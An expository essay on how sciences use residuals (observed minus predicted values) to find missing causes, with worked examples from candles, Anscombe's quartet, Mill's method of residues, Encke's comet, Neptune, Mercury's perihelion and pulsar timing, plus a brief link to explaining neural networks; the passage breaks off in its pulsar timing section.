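# Residual analysis: how sciences find what a model misses, and what carries over to neural network explanations

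## What a residual is and what can cause one

A residual is an observed value minus the value a model predicts for it. "Model" here means any rule that turns known facts into a prediction, such as a law of physics, a regression equation or a table of averages. If a timetable has a train arriving at 10:00 and it arrives at 10:04, the residual is +4 minutes. The size of the residuals shows how far off the model is. Their pattern can be more useful, because it can show that the model leaves something out or has something wrong. For example, astronomers found Neptune from small errors in the predicted path of Uranus.

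A candle will do for a worked example. Suppose the model is that a 200 mm candle loses 20 mm an hour, and somebody lights two of them and measures each with a ruler every hour (all heights in mm):

| Hours | Predicted | Candle A | Residual A | Candle B | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 181 | +1 | 177 | −3 |
| 2 | 160 | 157 | −3 | 158 | −2 |
| 3 | 140 | 142 | +2 | 139 | −1 |
| 4 | 120 | 123 | +3 | 121 | +1 |
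| 5 | 100 | 98 | −2 | 102 | +2 |
| 6 | 80 | 79 | −1 | 83 | +3 |

The two candles have the same six residuals in a different order, so any summary that ignores order is the same for both. The mean is zero and the squares add up to 28. But A's residuals go up and down, while B's rise at every step. Six different numbers can be arranged in 720 orders, two of which rise or fall throughout, so random shuffling would give a steady rise or fall about once in 360 tries. B's residuals are structured, meaning that they have a pattern (in time, in space, across units or against some variable) that chance alone would rarely produce. It helps to decide beforehand which patterns would count, since almost any six numbers show some pattern to a person who searches for one.

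The statistician Frank Anscombe made the same point in 1973 with four small data sets, now known as Anscombe's quartet. All four have the same best-fitting line and the same sum of squared residuals. Lancaster University's teaching slides, *Residuals*, show the residuals side by side. In the first data set they scatter. In the second they rise from −1.9 to +1.3 and fall back to −1.9, forming an arch because a straight line is the wrong shape for the data. In the third, ten residuals fall steadily and one is far above them at +3.2, because a single odd point has tilted the line. In the fourth, ten points share one x-value, and the eleventh, far to the right, has a residual of exactly zero because it alone determines the slope.

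### Herschel's residual phenomena and Mill's method

The English astronomer John Herschel gave the classic description of this practice in his *Preliminary Discourse on the Study of Natural Philosophy* (1830). For a complicated phenomenon, he advised calculating the effects of all the known causes, subtracting them, and treating whatever remained as a "residual phenomenon" that needed its own explanation. He thought the advanced sciences made most of their progress this way. According to Pence, in *Herschel's Methodology in the Scientific Community*, other philosophers of the day credited the book with reviving the study of scientific method.

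One of his examples was the speed of sound. The speed physicists calculated from their theory of how air carries a vibration was lower than the measured speed. They couldn't explain the gap for a long time, until Laplace realised that a sound wave heats the air it compresses. Including this heat in the calculation closed the gap. Another example came from chemistry, where Arfwedson discovered lithia (an oxide of the then unknown metal lithium) because a sulphate he had made from what he thought was magnesia weighed too much.

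The philosopher John Stuart Mill turned Herschel's advice into a formal rule, the method of residues, in *A System of Logic* (1843). Suppose that circumstances A, B and C precede effects a, b and c, and that earlier work has shown that A produces a and B produces b. Subtracting a and b leaves c, which must be the effect of C. Mill thought this method led to more unexpected results than any other, because people might not think to look for C until the obvious causes proved insufficient. He recognized that the inference holds only if C is the only circumstance left, and that an investigator can never be quite sure it is. He therefore considered the evidence incomplete until someone either produces C separately and observes its effect, or derives that effect from known laws.

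His contemporary William Whewell objected that the rule takes the hardest part for granted, because nature is not already divided into As, Bs and Cs. Mill agreed that this was the hardest part but replied that people still need a way to judge a conclusion once they have it. His reply seems a fair defence of the rule as a test, but it does not answer Whewell's objection to the rule as a guide to discovery, because subtraction yields only a quantity and somebody still has to work out what C is.

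The method's main weakness is that it relies on the investigator to calculate the known effects correctly before subtracting them. Any mistake or omission ends up in the remainder, where it looks just like a discovery. Mill gave the example of people in his time who asserted that one sex or race was innately superior in intellect. He wrote that they could prove it only by first subtracting every difference due to known bodily and social causes, which none of them had done.

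Subtraction also assumes that effects add up, and Mill knew that they often do not. Two forces acting on a body each have their full effect, as if the other were absent, but hydrogen and oxygen combine into water, which has the properties of neither. The same problem arises when effects multiply. Suppose extra water and fertiliser each triple a seedling's weight, so that it grows to 10 g untreated, 30 g with either treatment and 90 g with both. Each treatment alone adds 20 g, so if the effects added, the expected weight with both would be 50 g. Someone using the method of residues would look for a further cause of the remaining 40 g, but there is none, because the 40 g comes from the two effects multiplying.

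### A real residual with the wrong cause

Herschel's first example went wrong in another way. Encke's comet returns to the Sun about every 3.3 years, and Johann Encke had found that it kept arriving early, even after he allowed for the pull of the planets. Sekanina (2021), in *The End of an Era in Cometary Astronomy*, estimates that each revolution was about 2.7 hours shorter than the one before, which added up to five days over the ten revolutions from 1786 to 1819. Encke blamed drag from a thin medium filling space. Drag makes a comet lose energy and fall into a tighter orbit, which takes less time to complete. Herschel accepted the idea, believing there were other good reasons to think such a medium existed.

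The residual was real, but no medium caused it. Encke worked on the comet up to its 1858 return and found a nearly constant effect, as his theory required, but only because the effect happened to be near its peak and changing little in those years. It then shrank to barely half his value by 1895–1905. Friedrich Bessel had objected as early as 1836 that there was no other evidence for a medium and that drag could not explain comets that arrive late. He proposed that matter streaming off the comet pushes it, much as a gun recoils when fired, but his colleagues ignored him.

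More than a century later Whipple (1950), in *A Comet Model. I. The Acceleration of Comet Encke*, worked out a mechanism of this kind. The comet's nucleus is a rotating lump of ices and rock. Sunlight takes time to warm the ice beneath the surface, so the vapour leaves at an angle and pushes the nucleus forward or back along its orbit, depending on which way it spins. A loss of 0.2% of the comet's mass per revolution would be enough. Unlike drag, this mechanism can explain comets that return late as well as early. In 1979 Whipple and Sekanina added that the comet's axis was slowly turning, and that it must eventually start returning late instead of early. Recent orbit calculations show that this has happened, though the new effect is only about ten seconds per revolution. A successful prediction like this is better evidence for the proposed cause than any further refinement of the original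 residual, because it tests the cause against data other than the residual that suggested it.

### Five sources of a residual

Candle B's residuals could have come about in at least five ways:

- A missing cause. A draught blew during the first hour, when the candle lost 23 mm, and then died down, after which it lost about 19 mm an hour.
- A wrong law. The candle tapers, so it burns quickly at the thin top and slowly near the base, and no constant rate describes it.
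- A wrong input or calculation. The candle was really 196 mm tall and burns at 19 mm an hour. Put those figures into the same model and the residuals shrink to 0, 0, 0, +1, +1 and +1.
- Measurement error. The candle burned exactly as predicted, but the ruler stood 3 cm in front of it, and the observer read it from 50 cm away with one eye fixed 130 mm above the table. Geometry then makes a tall candle look too short and a short one too tall. Rounded to the millimetre, it gives precisely the six readings in the table.
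- Chance. Small irregularities in the wax and the wick happened to fall in that order.

In the measurement case, error produces a perfect trend in an ordinary candle, although people tend to think of measurement error as scatter. A structured residual is good evidence against pure chance, but it gives little evidence about which of the other four sources is at work. Moving the ruler, measuring the candle's width or closing the window would give more.

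### The noise floor

Some of the residual will usually survive any improvement to the model. The noise floor is the part of the residual that no model using the available inputs could predict. Write *y* for the observed value, *x* for the inputs, *m(x)* for the model's prediction and *μ(x)* for the true average of *y* over all cases with inputs *x*. For cases that played no part in fitting the model,

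mean of (*y* − *m(x)*)² = mean of (*y* − *μ(x)*)² + mean of (*μ(x)* − *m(x)*)².

The first term on the right is the noise floor, and the second is the model's error, which a better model could remove. An experimenter can estimate the floor by repeating the observation with the inputs held fixed. If the heights of fifty candles of the same make have a variance of 4 mm² after three hours of burning, and the model's mean squared residual at that time is 5 mm², a better model could reduce the mean squared residual by only 1 mm².

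The floor depends on the inputs. A model that also included wick thickness as an input might get well below 4 mm². With better records, an investigator can find that some of what looked like noise was the effect of a missing cause.

Small residuals, even ones close to the floor, don't show that a model is right. A flexible model can fit the data even if it is wrong. A polynomial with six coefficients passes exactly through any six readings, so it leaves candle A with no residual, but it then predicts that the candle will be 95 mm tall after seven hours, 16 mm taller than it was at six. A wrong model can also fit without being flexible. Encke's medium had only one adjustable constant and still matched seven decades of returns. And when a missing cause varies together with one that the model includes, the model can fit well while attributing both effects to the included cause, which statisticians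 call omitted-variable bias.

### Residuals become routine

For a long time, statisticians who closely examined an individual residual were often deciding whether to discard the reading. In *Rejection of Outliers*, Anscombe (1960) noted that they had been proposing rules for this for a hundred years. He suggested treating such rules as insurance policies, with the analyst giving up a little precision when the data are good in return for protection when a reading is spurious.

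Three years later he and John Tukey published a much broader treatment, *The Examination and Analysis of Residuals*. Anscombe and Tukey (1963) fitted an average effect for each row and column of a data table, then described graphical and numerical ways to study what was left. Hoaglin (2003), in *John W. Tukey and Data Analysis*, reports that several of these techniques also suit other kinds of regression and have become widely used.

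One technique that Tukey developed over these decades deals with the seedling problem. The four weights go in a table, with water varying by row and fertiliser by column. The overall mean is 40 g, and each row and column effect is −20 g without the treatment and +20 g with it. Adding these up predicts 0, 40, 40 and 80 g, but the actual weights are 10, 30, 30 and 90 g, so the residuals are +10, −10, −10 and +10 g. Multiplying each cell's row effect by its column effect and dividing by the mean gives the same four numbers. Tukey's advice was to plot the residuals against these products and find the slope. A slope near zero means that adding the effects was adequate, and a slope of one, as here, means that the analyst should take logarithms. On a logarithmic scale the two treatments do add up, and the residuals vanish. The residuals therefore show that no third cause is needed here, which Mill's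 rule could not show.

Anscombe was still complaining in 1973 that textbooks and computer programs neglected graphs. He opened his article, in a passage reproduced in Cherry's *Simple Linear Regression*, by mocking the belief that numerical calculations are exact while graphs are rough. Students now learn early to plot residuals. In slides from Lancaster University, they learn to check that the residuals average about zero, and to plot them against the fitted values, against each variable in the model and against variables it leaves out, such as the order the data came in.

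### Residuals of an explanation

The same subtraction applies when researchers try to explain a neural network. A network computes in layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input. The full calculation is too long for anyone to follow directly, so an explanation gives a simpler description of the network's activations or final outputs. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The residual is the difference between the numbers the network computes and the numbers the description gives. It contains whatever the explanation missed, which may include something the network uses.

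## Neptune and Mercury: a missing planet and a wrong law

In the nineteenth century, Uranus and Mercury both deviated from their calculated orbits, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed each discrepancy to an unseen planet. Observers found Neptune, the planet disturbing Uranus, close to where he had told them to look. The planet he proposed for Mercury did not exist, and the discrepancy arose because Newton's law of gravity was slightly wrong.

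### Uranus drifts from its tables

William Herschel, John's father, discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers had recorded it as a star as early as 1690, so the observations soon covered more than one of its 84-year orbits. Astronomers predicted its path using Newton's law of gravity, under which any two bodies attract each other with a force that weakens as the square of the distance between them. They began with the ellipse that Uranus would follow if only the Sun pulled on it, then added the disturbances from Jupiter and Saturn.

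Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo (2024), in *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited*, recomputed the planets' motions and found that Jupiter and Saturn can shift Uranus by more than a degree (3,600 arcseconds). Uranus's unexplained shift was about 30 arcseconds in 1832 and about 120 by the mid-1840s, or a fifteenth of the Moon's width. The philosopher of science George Smith points out in *Closing the Loop* that the larger disturbances would have hidden this pattern if astronomers had not subtracted them first.

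Alexis Bouvard, who published new tables of Uranus in 1821, could not fit one orbit to both the old and the recent observations. According to MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets*, he left open whether the old observations were wrong or some "foreign and unperceived cause" was acting on the planet. Uranus soon departed from the positions in the new tables too, so errors in the old observations could not be the whole explanation.

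Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, quote Le Verrier's complaint that people had proposed a resisting ether, a large moon, an unknown planet and a failure of the law of gravity at great distances to explain Uranus's drift, all without support. Someone also suggested that a comet had hit Uranus, but a single impact would have changed the orbit once, and the drift kept changing.

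Le Verrier first checked whether the discrepancy in Uranus's motion came from a calculation error. As *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) describes, he recalculated the planet's whole motion from scratch instead of adapting existing solutions, and his surviving calculations for the discovery fill about 1,300 pages. He then went through the proposed causes and concluded that only a body acting on Uranus continuously and slowly could explain the discrepancy. In Cambridge, the young mathematician John Couch Adams was working on the same idea, but he published nothing until after the discovery.

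George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, suspected that the law of gravity might be failing. Adams and Le Verrier had inferred a planet from a drift in Uranus's direction as seen from the Sun, but Airy had found that Uranus's distance from the Sun also differed from predictions. He asked both men whether their planet would explain this too. The answer would provide an independent check on the planet, using data other than the residual that had suggested it. According to *John Couch Adams* (2020), Airy considered the question an *experimentum crucis*, a test that would decide the matter. Adams did not reply, but Le Verrier did, and his answer convinced Airy.

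In September 1846 Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, searched on the night the letter arrived. They found an object within one degree of the predicted place that was not on their star chart and had moved by the next night.

### A good position from a wrong orbit

Sears Cook Walker at the US Naval Observatory then found that a French astronomer had recorded Neptune in 1795, mistaking it for a star. Walker could now use half a century of motion to calculate a proper orbit, which was very different from the predicted ones. In the table, a distance of 1 is the Earth's distance from the Sun, and an eccentricity of 0 is a circle.

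| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun | 36.2 | 37.3 | 30.1 |
| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Period (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Mass (Neptune = 1) | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1 |

The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce announced that Neptune was not the planet predicted by the calculations and that Galle's discovery was "a happy accident". Kent (2011) recounts in *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* that the president of Harvard asked Peirce to suppress the claim and the German mathematician Carl Jacobi called it monstrous. But Airy accepted that Peirce had shown that Le Verrier's orbit was wrong.

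Peirce was right about the orbit, but the position was not an accident. Uranus moves faster than Neptune and overtook it in 1821, so Neptune pulled Uranus forward before then and held it back afterwards. The date this pull reversed shows when the unknown planet lay in the same direction as Uranus. Smith explains that the residual was enough to locate Neptune mostly because the observations happened to fall on both sides of this date.

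The remaining step was to project the planet's position forward 25 years, in which time Neptune covers about 55°. Le Verrier's orbit was too large, and a planet with its period of 217 years would average only 41°. But his orbit was also too eccentric, and it placed the planet near its closest point to the Sun, where planets move fastest. This largely made up for the error in distance, so his planet covered a little over 50°.

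The mass and the distance were much harder to separate, because a heavy planet far away pulls about as hard as a light one nearby. Neptune passes roughly 11 astronomical units from Uranus. A planet with twice Neptune's mass would pull equally hard from 15.4 units away, or about 35 units from the Sun. Adams and Le Verrier both started from a distance of about 38 units, which they took from a rule of thumb for the spacing of the planets. The rule had worked for every planet up to Uranus, but it fails for Neptune.

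Astronomers also had to work out, from the same data, the orbit that Uranus would follow without Neptune. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, counts seven unknowns, three for Neptune and four for the undisturbed orbit of Uranus. Neptune's pull alone would account for a deviation of almost 550 arcseconds. But a slightly different ellipse for Uranus shifts the planet's position by nearly the opposite amount over those decades, so fitting an ellipse to the observations hid most of Neptune's effect. A large missing cause can therefore leave only a small residual if the model has constants that adjust to absorb its effect.

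A residual underdetermines its source when several sources would leave the same residual. An unseen planet with any of a range of masses and orbits could have explained the residuals in Uranus's motion, though nearly all of these solutions put the planet in about the same part of the sky in 1846. Telescope observations resolved the remaining ambiguity. Neptune showed a disc, as a planet should, and its moon's orbit gave its mass. It also turned out to cause small disturbances in Saturn's motion that nobody had noticed.

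The same method later led to Pluto, which was not the source of the residuals it was meant to explain. Percival Lowell, an American astronomer, thought that Uranus still strayed slightly from its predicted path, and he used the residuals to predict a ninth planet. Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto at Lowell's observatory in 1930. But Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo calculate that Pluto and its moon Charon shift Neptune by only a few thousandths of an arcsecond over a full orbit of Neptune, and Uranus by less. Smith describes how Myles Standish removed the Uranus residuals in 1993 by correcting a wrong input, Neptune's mass, with a better value from a spacecraft fly-by and readjusting the orbit of Uranus.

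### The Great Inequality of Jupiter and Saturn

Neptune is a famous but unusual case. Smith calls it the only planet in the solar system discovered from a residual of this kind. More often, astronomers found that they had miscalculated the effect of something they already knew about.

By the 1720s astronomers knew that Jupiter and Saturn were departing from their expected motions over a very long period. Edmond Halley treated the change as a permanent drift. Leonhard Euler calculated the planets' effects on each other in the 1740s, but his first approximation did not come close to explaining it. In 1785 Pierre-Simon Laplace carried the approximation further and found a fluctuation with a period of nearly 900 years. At its peak it displaces Saturn by one degree, thirty times the Uranus residual, and Jupiter by almost half a degree.

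Jupiter overtakes Saturn about every 20 years. As Jupiter approaches, it pulls Saturn back, and once past, it pulls Saturn forward. If both planets moved in circles around the same centre, the two effects would cancel, as Newton had assumed. But their orbits are slightly off-centre, so the planets are a little closer together on one side of the meeting than on the other, and a small effect remains.

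Each meeting is a little more than two-thirds of the way around the sky from the last. After three meetings, or about 59 years, the planets are almost back where they started, and two of the three leftover effects have the same sign. These add up for about 450 years, until the slow shift in the meeting places reverses the balance. Smith warns that this account is simplified, because the orbits' tilt and changing shapes also matter.

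Astronomers had known since antiquity that these orbits were off-centre, so Laplace did not need a new body or a new law. A similar error had almost led astronomers to revise Newton's law of gravity in the 1740s. The Moon's orbit slowly turns, and Alexis Clairaut could account for only half of the turning. He proposed adding a term to the law, but in 1749 he found that taking his approximation further explained the missing half. Euler concluded that when calculation and observation disagreed in future, he would be justified in doubting the calculation first.

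### Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds

A planet's perihelion is the point of its orbit closest to the Sun. If Mercury and the Sun were alone and Newton's law held exactly, the perihelion would stay fixed. In fact it advances a little with each orbit. Berche and Medina give a breakdown, here in arcseconds per century and rounded:

| Source | Advance |
|---|---|
| Slow wobble of the Earth's axis | 5,025.6 |
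| Venus | 277.9 |
| Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Earth | 90.0 |
| Other planets and the Sun's shape | 10.0 |
| **Calculated total** | **5,557.2** |
| **Observed** | **5,599.7** |
| **Residual** | **42.6** |

The largest entry comes from observing on a wobbling Earth, not from Mercury's own motion. The residual is less than 1% of the observed advance, but its uncertainty is only about 0.9 arcseconds, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

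Le Verrier announced the excess in 1859, at 38 arcseconds per century. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the estimate to 43 in 1882, using more observations of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) describes how Le Verrier applied the assumption that had worked for Neptune and proposed either a planet inside Mercury's orbit or a ring of debris there. The proposed planet soon became known as Vulcan.

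As with Neptune, the residual did not determine Vulcan's mass. Pogossian (2022), in *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion*, derives how the advance depends on Vulcan's mass and its distance from Mercury. For a body well inside Mercury's orbit, the advance depends, to a first approximation, on the body's mass times the square of its distance from the Sun, so a Vulcan half as far out would need four times the mass to produce the same advance. Astronomers also had no counterpart to Uranus's 1821 overtaking of Neptune from which to work out where Vulcan was in its orbit.

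It would also have been hard to see. According to the website Fourmilab, observers could easily spot such a planet only during a total solar eclipse or as it crossed the Sun's disc. A French amateur, Edmond Lescarbault, believed he had seen a crossing in March 1859, but nobody could find Vulcan again. Others reported similar sightings, and *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions a published list of supposed crossings by unknown bodies from 1761 to 1865.

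In 1895, Newcomb considered other sources for the residuals. A ring of matter between Mercury and Venus could account for them, though the obituary on MacTutor says he put little emphasis on this idea. According to Smith, he eventually rejected every proposal he reviewed, many because they would have disturbed the other inner planets too much. A flattened Sun would have made Mercury's orbit turn, but the required flattening would have been visible at the Sun's edge, and measurements ruled it out.

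The remaining possibility was that the law of gravity was wrong. Hall, in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* (1894), proposed that gravity falls slightly faster than the square of the distance. Newton had shown that if the exponent is 2 + δ, a planet in a nearly circular orbit travels 360°/√(1 − δ) from one perihelion to the next. With δ = 0.00000016, that is 0.104 arcseconds more than a full turn. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the excess adds up to 43 arcseconds a century.

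Newcomb adopted this correction for his tables, and it was also compatible with the motions of Venus, the Earth and Mars, given the large uncertainties for those planets. But it conflicted with the motion of the Moon, whose orbit also turns. By 1903 Ernest Brown had calculated that turning well enough to limit any change in the exponent to 0.00000004, a quarter of what Hall needed.

### General relativity's answer

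In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, gives the missing amount. In this theory mass curves space and slows time, so gravity near the Sun departs slightly from Newton's law. The extra advance per orbit, in radians, is

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* the planet's average distance and *e* its eccentricity. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43.0 per century. Astronomers had already measured every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. An unfinished version of the theory two years earlier had given him only 18.

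Hall's exponent and Einstein's formula fit Mercury about equally well, but they differ for the other planets. A changed exponent adds the same angle to every orbit, whatever the planet. The relativistic angle shrinks with distance from the Sun. Smith gives the figures, in arcseconds per century:

| Planet | Newcomb's exponent | General relativity | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.37 | 42.98 | 43.1 |
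| Venus | 16.98 | 8.61 | 8.65 |
| Earth | 10.45 | 3.84 | 3.85 |
| Mars | 5.55 | 1.35 | 1.36 |

Newcomb could not have chosen between them, because his uncertainty for Venus alone was more than 36 arcseconds. No one clearly detected the effect in Venus until the 1950s. Before that, the main independent check came from the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers measured the Sun's gravity bending starlight.

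A flattened Sun would have failed the same comparison. MathPages explains that the Sun has a single amount of flattening, so a value chosen to match the perihelion advance that relativity predicts for one planet would give the wrong advance for the others.

### Smith's account: closing the loop

Smith finds that Newton's theory of gravity had at least one widely recognised discrepancy throughout the three centuries after 1687, except for the roughly thirty years between Laplace's successes and the trouble with Uranus. If one failed prediction were enough to refute a theory, astronomers would have rejected Newton's within about a year. Smith argues that they were always judging it by something other than whether every prediction held.

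On his account, they first calculated how a body would move if the known forces were the only ones. They compared this with observation, looked for a pattern in the difference and searched for a physical source. The source had to be robust, meaning that it had other effects they could confirm. They then added the source and its other effects to the calculation and subtracted the new prediction from the observations. This usually exposed a smaller residual, and they repeated the process. A discrepancy counted against Newton's law only if they could not find any robust source for it that was compatible with the law.

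Each round also tests the earlier ones. If astronomers had left Saturn's pull out of the Uranus calculation, or got it badly wrong, they would not have seen the clear pattern that led to Neptune. Smith concludes that a residual with a clear pattern is some evidence for everything astronomers subtracted to reach it. This argument is good when the earlier corrections are large compared with the new residual, but weaker when adjustable constants could have produced the pattern.

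### The Earth's uneven rotation

Smith's best example is the theory of the Moon's motion that Brown completed in 1919, which had more than 1,400 gravitational terms. It still did not match the observations, so he had to add a term with no physical explanation, which he called the Great Empirical Term. Without it, the Moon's observed position drifted up to 15 arcseconds from the predicted one and back over roughly 225 years.

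Brown thought some unknown force might be acting on the Moon, or the Earth's rotation might be uneven. Astronomers at the time used the Earth's rotation as their clock, so if it ran fast or slow, the Moon would seem to fall behind or run ahead even if its motion was regular.

These explanations predict different things elsewhere in the solar system. An unknown force on the Moon would not be expected to produce the same pattern in the planets. A clock error would shift the apparent position of every body in proportion to how fast that body moves across the sky. The Moon takes about 27 seconds to move 15 arcseconds, so a clock error that displaced it by that much would also displace Mercury by about 4.7 arcseconds along its orbit, Venus by 1.8, and the Sun, as seen from the Earth, by 1.1.

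In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones compared the residuals of Mercury and the Sun with those of the Moon. For Mercury, he corrected Newcomb's theory for general relativity and subtracted it from the observations. He then multiplied the residuals by about three, the ratio of the Moon's speed to Mercury's, and scaled the Sun's residuals in the equivalent way. The points fell along the Moon's curve, and observations of Venus from 1835 onwards gave a similar match. These matches showed that the error was in the clock, which was the Earth's rotation.

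Astronomers stopped using the Earth's rotation as their standard of time in 1950, and atomic clocks have since confirmed that the rotation rate fluctuates. The deciding evidence was agreement between residuals, because the size and shape of the Moon's residual alone could not show whether the cause was a force or a bad clock. Astronomers now compare residuals across many pulsars in the same way.

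Smith also concludes that the unexplained term turned out to be better evidence for the rest of Brown's theory than a perfect fit would have been. Hundreds of gravitational terms went into the lunar and planetary theories, and an error in many of them would have spoiled the match, whereas a perfect fit might have come from adjusting the constants.

### Can a hidden body always save a theory?

In the more familiar hypothetico-deductive view of testing, scientists deduce predictions from a theory and compare them with observations, and agreement supports the theory. The French physicist Pierre Duhem held that all scientific evidence is of this kind. He concluded that any other law that fits the same observations equally well is just as acceptable.

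Uranus poses a problem for a simple version of this view. The failed predictions of its path would count against Newton's law until Galle found Neptune, even though the discovery did not change the law. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that predicting a planet's path requires both the law of gravity and the assumption that no other forces matter, which the law does not supply. A failed prediction may mean only that this assumption was false.

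If astronomers can always blame an unseen body for a residual, they never have to give up the law. Le Verrier proposed unseen bodies to explain the residuals of both Uranus and Mercury, and the residuals alone did not show that he was right about the first and wrong about the second.

Neptune passed every further observational check, but no one could repeat an observation that supported Vulcan. Inventing another cause was also hard, because matter placed near Mercury also pulls on Venus and the Earth, and a law of gravity altered to fit Mercury also changes the Moon's predicted motion. In a system with many well-observed bodies, an invented cause usually disturbs another body more than observations allow. With only one planet and one residual, the worry about invented causes would be justified.

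A weakness of Smith's rule is that it sets no deadline for finding a source. Fifty-six years passed between Le Verrier's announcement and Einstein's answer, and failure to find a source never proves that there isn't one. Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's observation that nothing at the time marked Mercury's anomaly as the important one. The motions of the Moon and Encke's comet also differed from predictions, and both differences turned out to have causes that didn't require changing Newton's law. An astronomer in 1900 could reasonably have expected an ordinary explanation for Mercury too. Smith accepts that the long failure did not expose the law's limits until there was a better theory to compare the law with. His rule seems more useful for describing how astronomers reached their verdict than for deciding when to reach it.

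Duhem was also partly right. Throughout those two centuries, a law nobody had yet thought of, general relativity, fitted the planets at least as well as Newton's. Smith concedes that no amount of agreement in weak gravity could have ruled it out, but he replies that the sources astronomers had identified using Newton's law survived the change of law. Under general relativity, Neptune still disturbs Uranus, the off-centre orbits still cause the Great Inequality, and the planets still turn Mercury's orbit by about 532 arcseconds a century. Newton's law remains a very close approximation in the solar system, so the effects that astronomers had calculated from it and subtracted were still nearly correct.

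Astronomers now face a similar choice with galaxies. The outer parts of galaxies rotate faster than the gravity of their visible matter allows, so either there is unseen "dark matter" or gravity works differently on that scale. Berche and Medina compare dark matter to the extra planet and describe changing the law at large distances as a current debate. Smith notes that much dark matter research still relies on Newton's law, as the search for Neptune did. By the standard that separated Neptune from Vulcan, a galaxy's rotation alone cannot settle the question, because investigators can usually place unseen mass wherever the rotation requires it. Dark matter must also account for other effects, such as how strongly the same galaxy bends light from behind it. A modified law must fit galaxies, clusters of galaxies and the solar system with the same constants, which is the kind of test that Hall's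 exponent failed.

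## Pulsar timing: telling causes apart by how residuals agree

A pulsar is a spinning neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star, whose radio beam sweeps past the Earth once per turn, so telescopes record it as a series of pulses. The steadiest pulsars turn hundreds of times a second and keep time about as well as atomic clocks, so astronomers can measure shifts of less than a millionth of a second in pulse arrival times. Many causes produce shifts that small, and astronomers often cannot identify the cause from one pulsar's residuals. But some causes affect all pulsars alike, while the effects of others depend on a pulsar's position in the sky, so astronomers can tell them apart by checking which pulsars' residuals agree.

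### What a timing residual contains

A timing residual is the time a pulse arrives minus the time the model predicts. The model starts with the pulsar's spin. If the pulsar turns *ν* times a second and this rate changes by *ν̇* each second (negative, since pulsars slow down), then after *t* seconds it has made *νt* + ½*ν̇t*² turns. A pulse is due at every whole turn.

The Earth's motion complicates this. Light takes 499 seconds to travel from the Sun to the Earth, so pulses from a pulsar in the plane of the Earth's orbit arrive up to 499 seconds early when the Earth is on the near side of the Sun, and up to 499 seconds late half a year later. Astronomers therefore use the positions of the pulsar and the Earth to convert each arrival time to the time the pulse would have reached the solar system's centre of mass.

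Astronomers don't know all these quantities exactly beforehand, so they adjust them to fit the arrival times. In *The NANOGrav 15-year Data Set*, Agazie, Anumarlapudi and colleagues (2023) fitted each pulsar's spin, slowdown, position, motion across the sky and parallax (a measure of distance). For a pulsar with a companion, they also fitted at least five orbital quantities.

Each kind of error leaves its own shape in the residuals. A wrong spin rate leaves a straight line, a wrong slowdown rate leaves a parabola, and a wrong position leaves a wave with a period of one year. A planet missing from the model leaves a wave with the planet's orbital period, because the planet's pull moves the pulsar towards and away from the Earth.

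### The retracted planet of PSR 1829−10

In July 1991 Matthew Bailes, Andrew Lyne and Setnam Shemar announced a planet orbiting the pulsar PSR 1829−10. The pulsar's residuals rose and fell every six months. In January 1992 Lyne and Bailes withdrew the claim.

Lyne and Bailes had started with a slightly wrong position for the pulsar. An error of six arcminutes, a fifth of the Moon's width, can leave a yearly wave of 0.87 seconds in the residuals. Because the Earth's orbit is an ellipse, the error also adds a ripple with a six-month period and 1/120 of the height, or about 7 milliseconds. A planet with ten times the Earth's mass, orbiting the pulsar every six months, would produce a wave of nearly the same size. Lyne and Bailes had treated the Earth's orbit as a circle when correcting for the position, so they removed the yearly wave but left the ripple. When they recalculated with the right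 position and the true orbit, the apparent planet disappeared.

Neither mistake would have been enough on its own. With the right position, there would have been no error for the ellipse to distort, and with the true orbit, correcting the position would have removed the ripple along with the wave. Comparing the pulsar with others would therefore have been of limited help. A simple error in the Earth's orbit would appear in all of them, but this one appears only in a pulsar whose assumed position is badly wrong, so it looks like a property of that pulsar. The period was a better clue, because it was exactly half an Earth year and a distant planet's orbit should be unrelated to the Earth's.

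### The planets of PSR B1257+12

In the same month as the retraction, Aleksander Wolszczan and Dale Frail reported two planets around another pulsar, PSR B1257+12, which turns 161 times a second. The planets' orbital periods were 66.5 and 98.2 days, with no obvious connection to the Earth's year. Frail had measured the pulsar's position with a radio telescope array, so the position did not depend on the timing fit.

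The planets' pull on each other provided an independent check. The inner planet completes almost three orbits while the outer one completes two, so the small pulls build up for years, as they do for Jupiter and Saturn. Theorists calculated that each planet should run alternately ahead of and behind a steady orbit, over a cycle of about five and a half years. By 1994 Wolszczan had detected these changes. They are strong evidence for the planets, because two waves left over from a faulty calculation would not be expected to affect each other in this way.

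A planetary explanation for a third pulsar, PSR B1828−11, failed a different check. The shape of its pulses varied along with their timing, and planets could not change the shape. Astronomers instead attributed the variations to a wobble in the pulsar's spin axis.

### Three patterns across the sky

A gravitational wave is a ripple in space that alternately stretches and squeezes distances as it passes. *Pulsar timing arrays* (Mingarelli, Casey-Clyde and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a wave changing distances by one part in 10¹⁵ shifts pulse arrival times by around 100 nanoseconds over a decade. Irregular spin can cause the same shift in any single pulsar. To tell the two causes apart, astronomers time dozens of pulsars for years, as a "pulsar timing array", and calculate the correlation between each pair's residuals.

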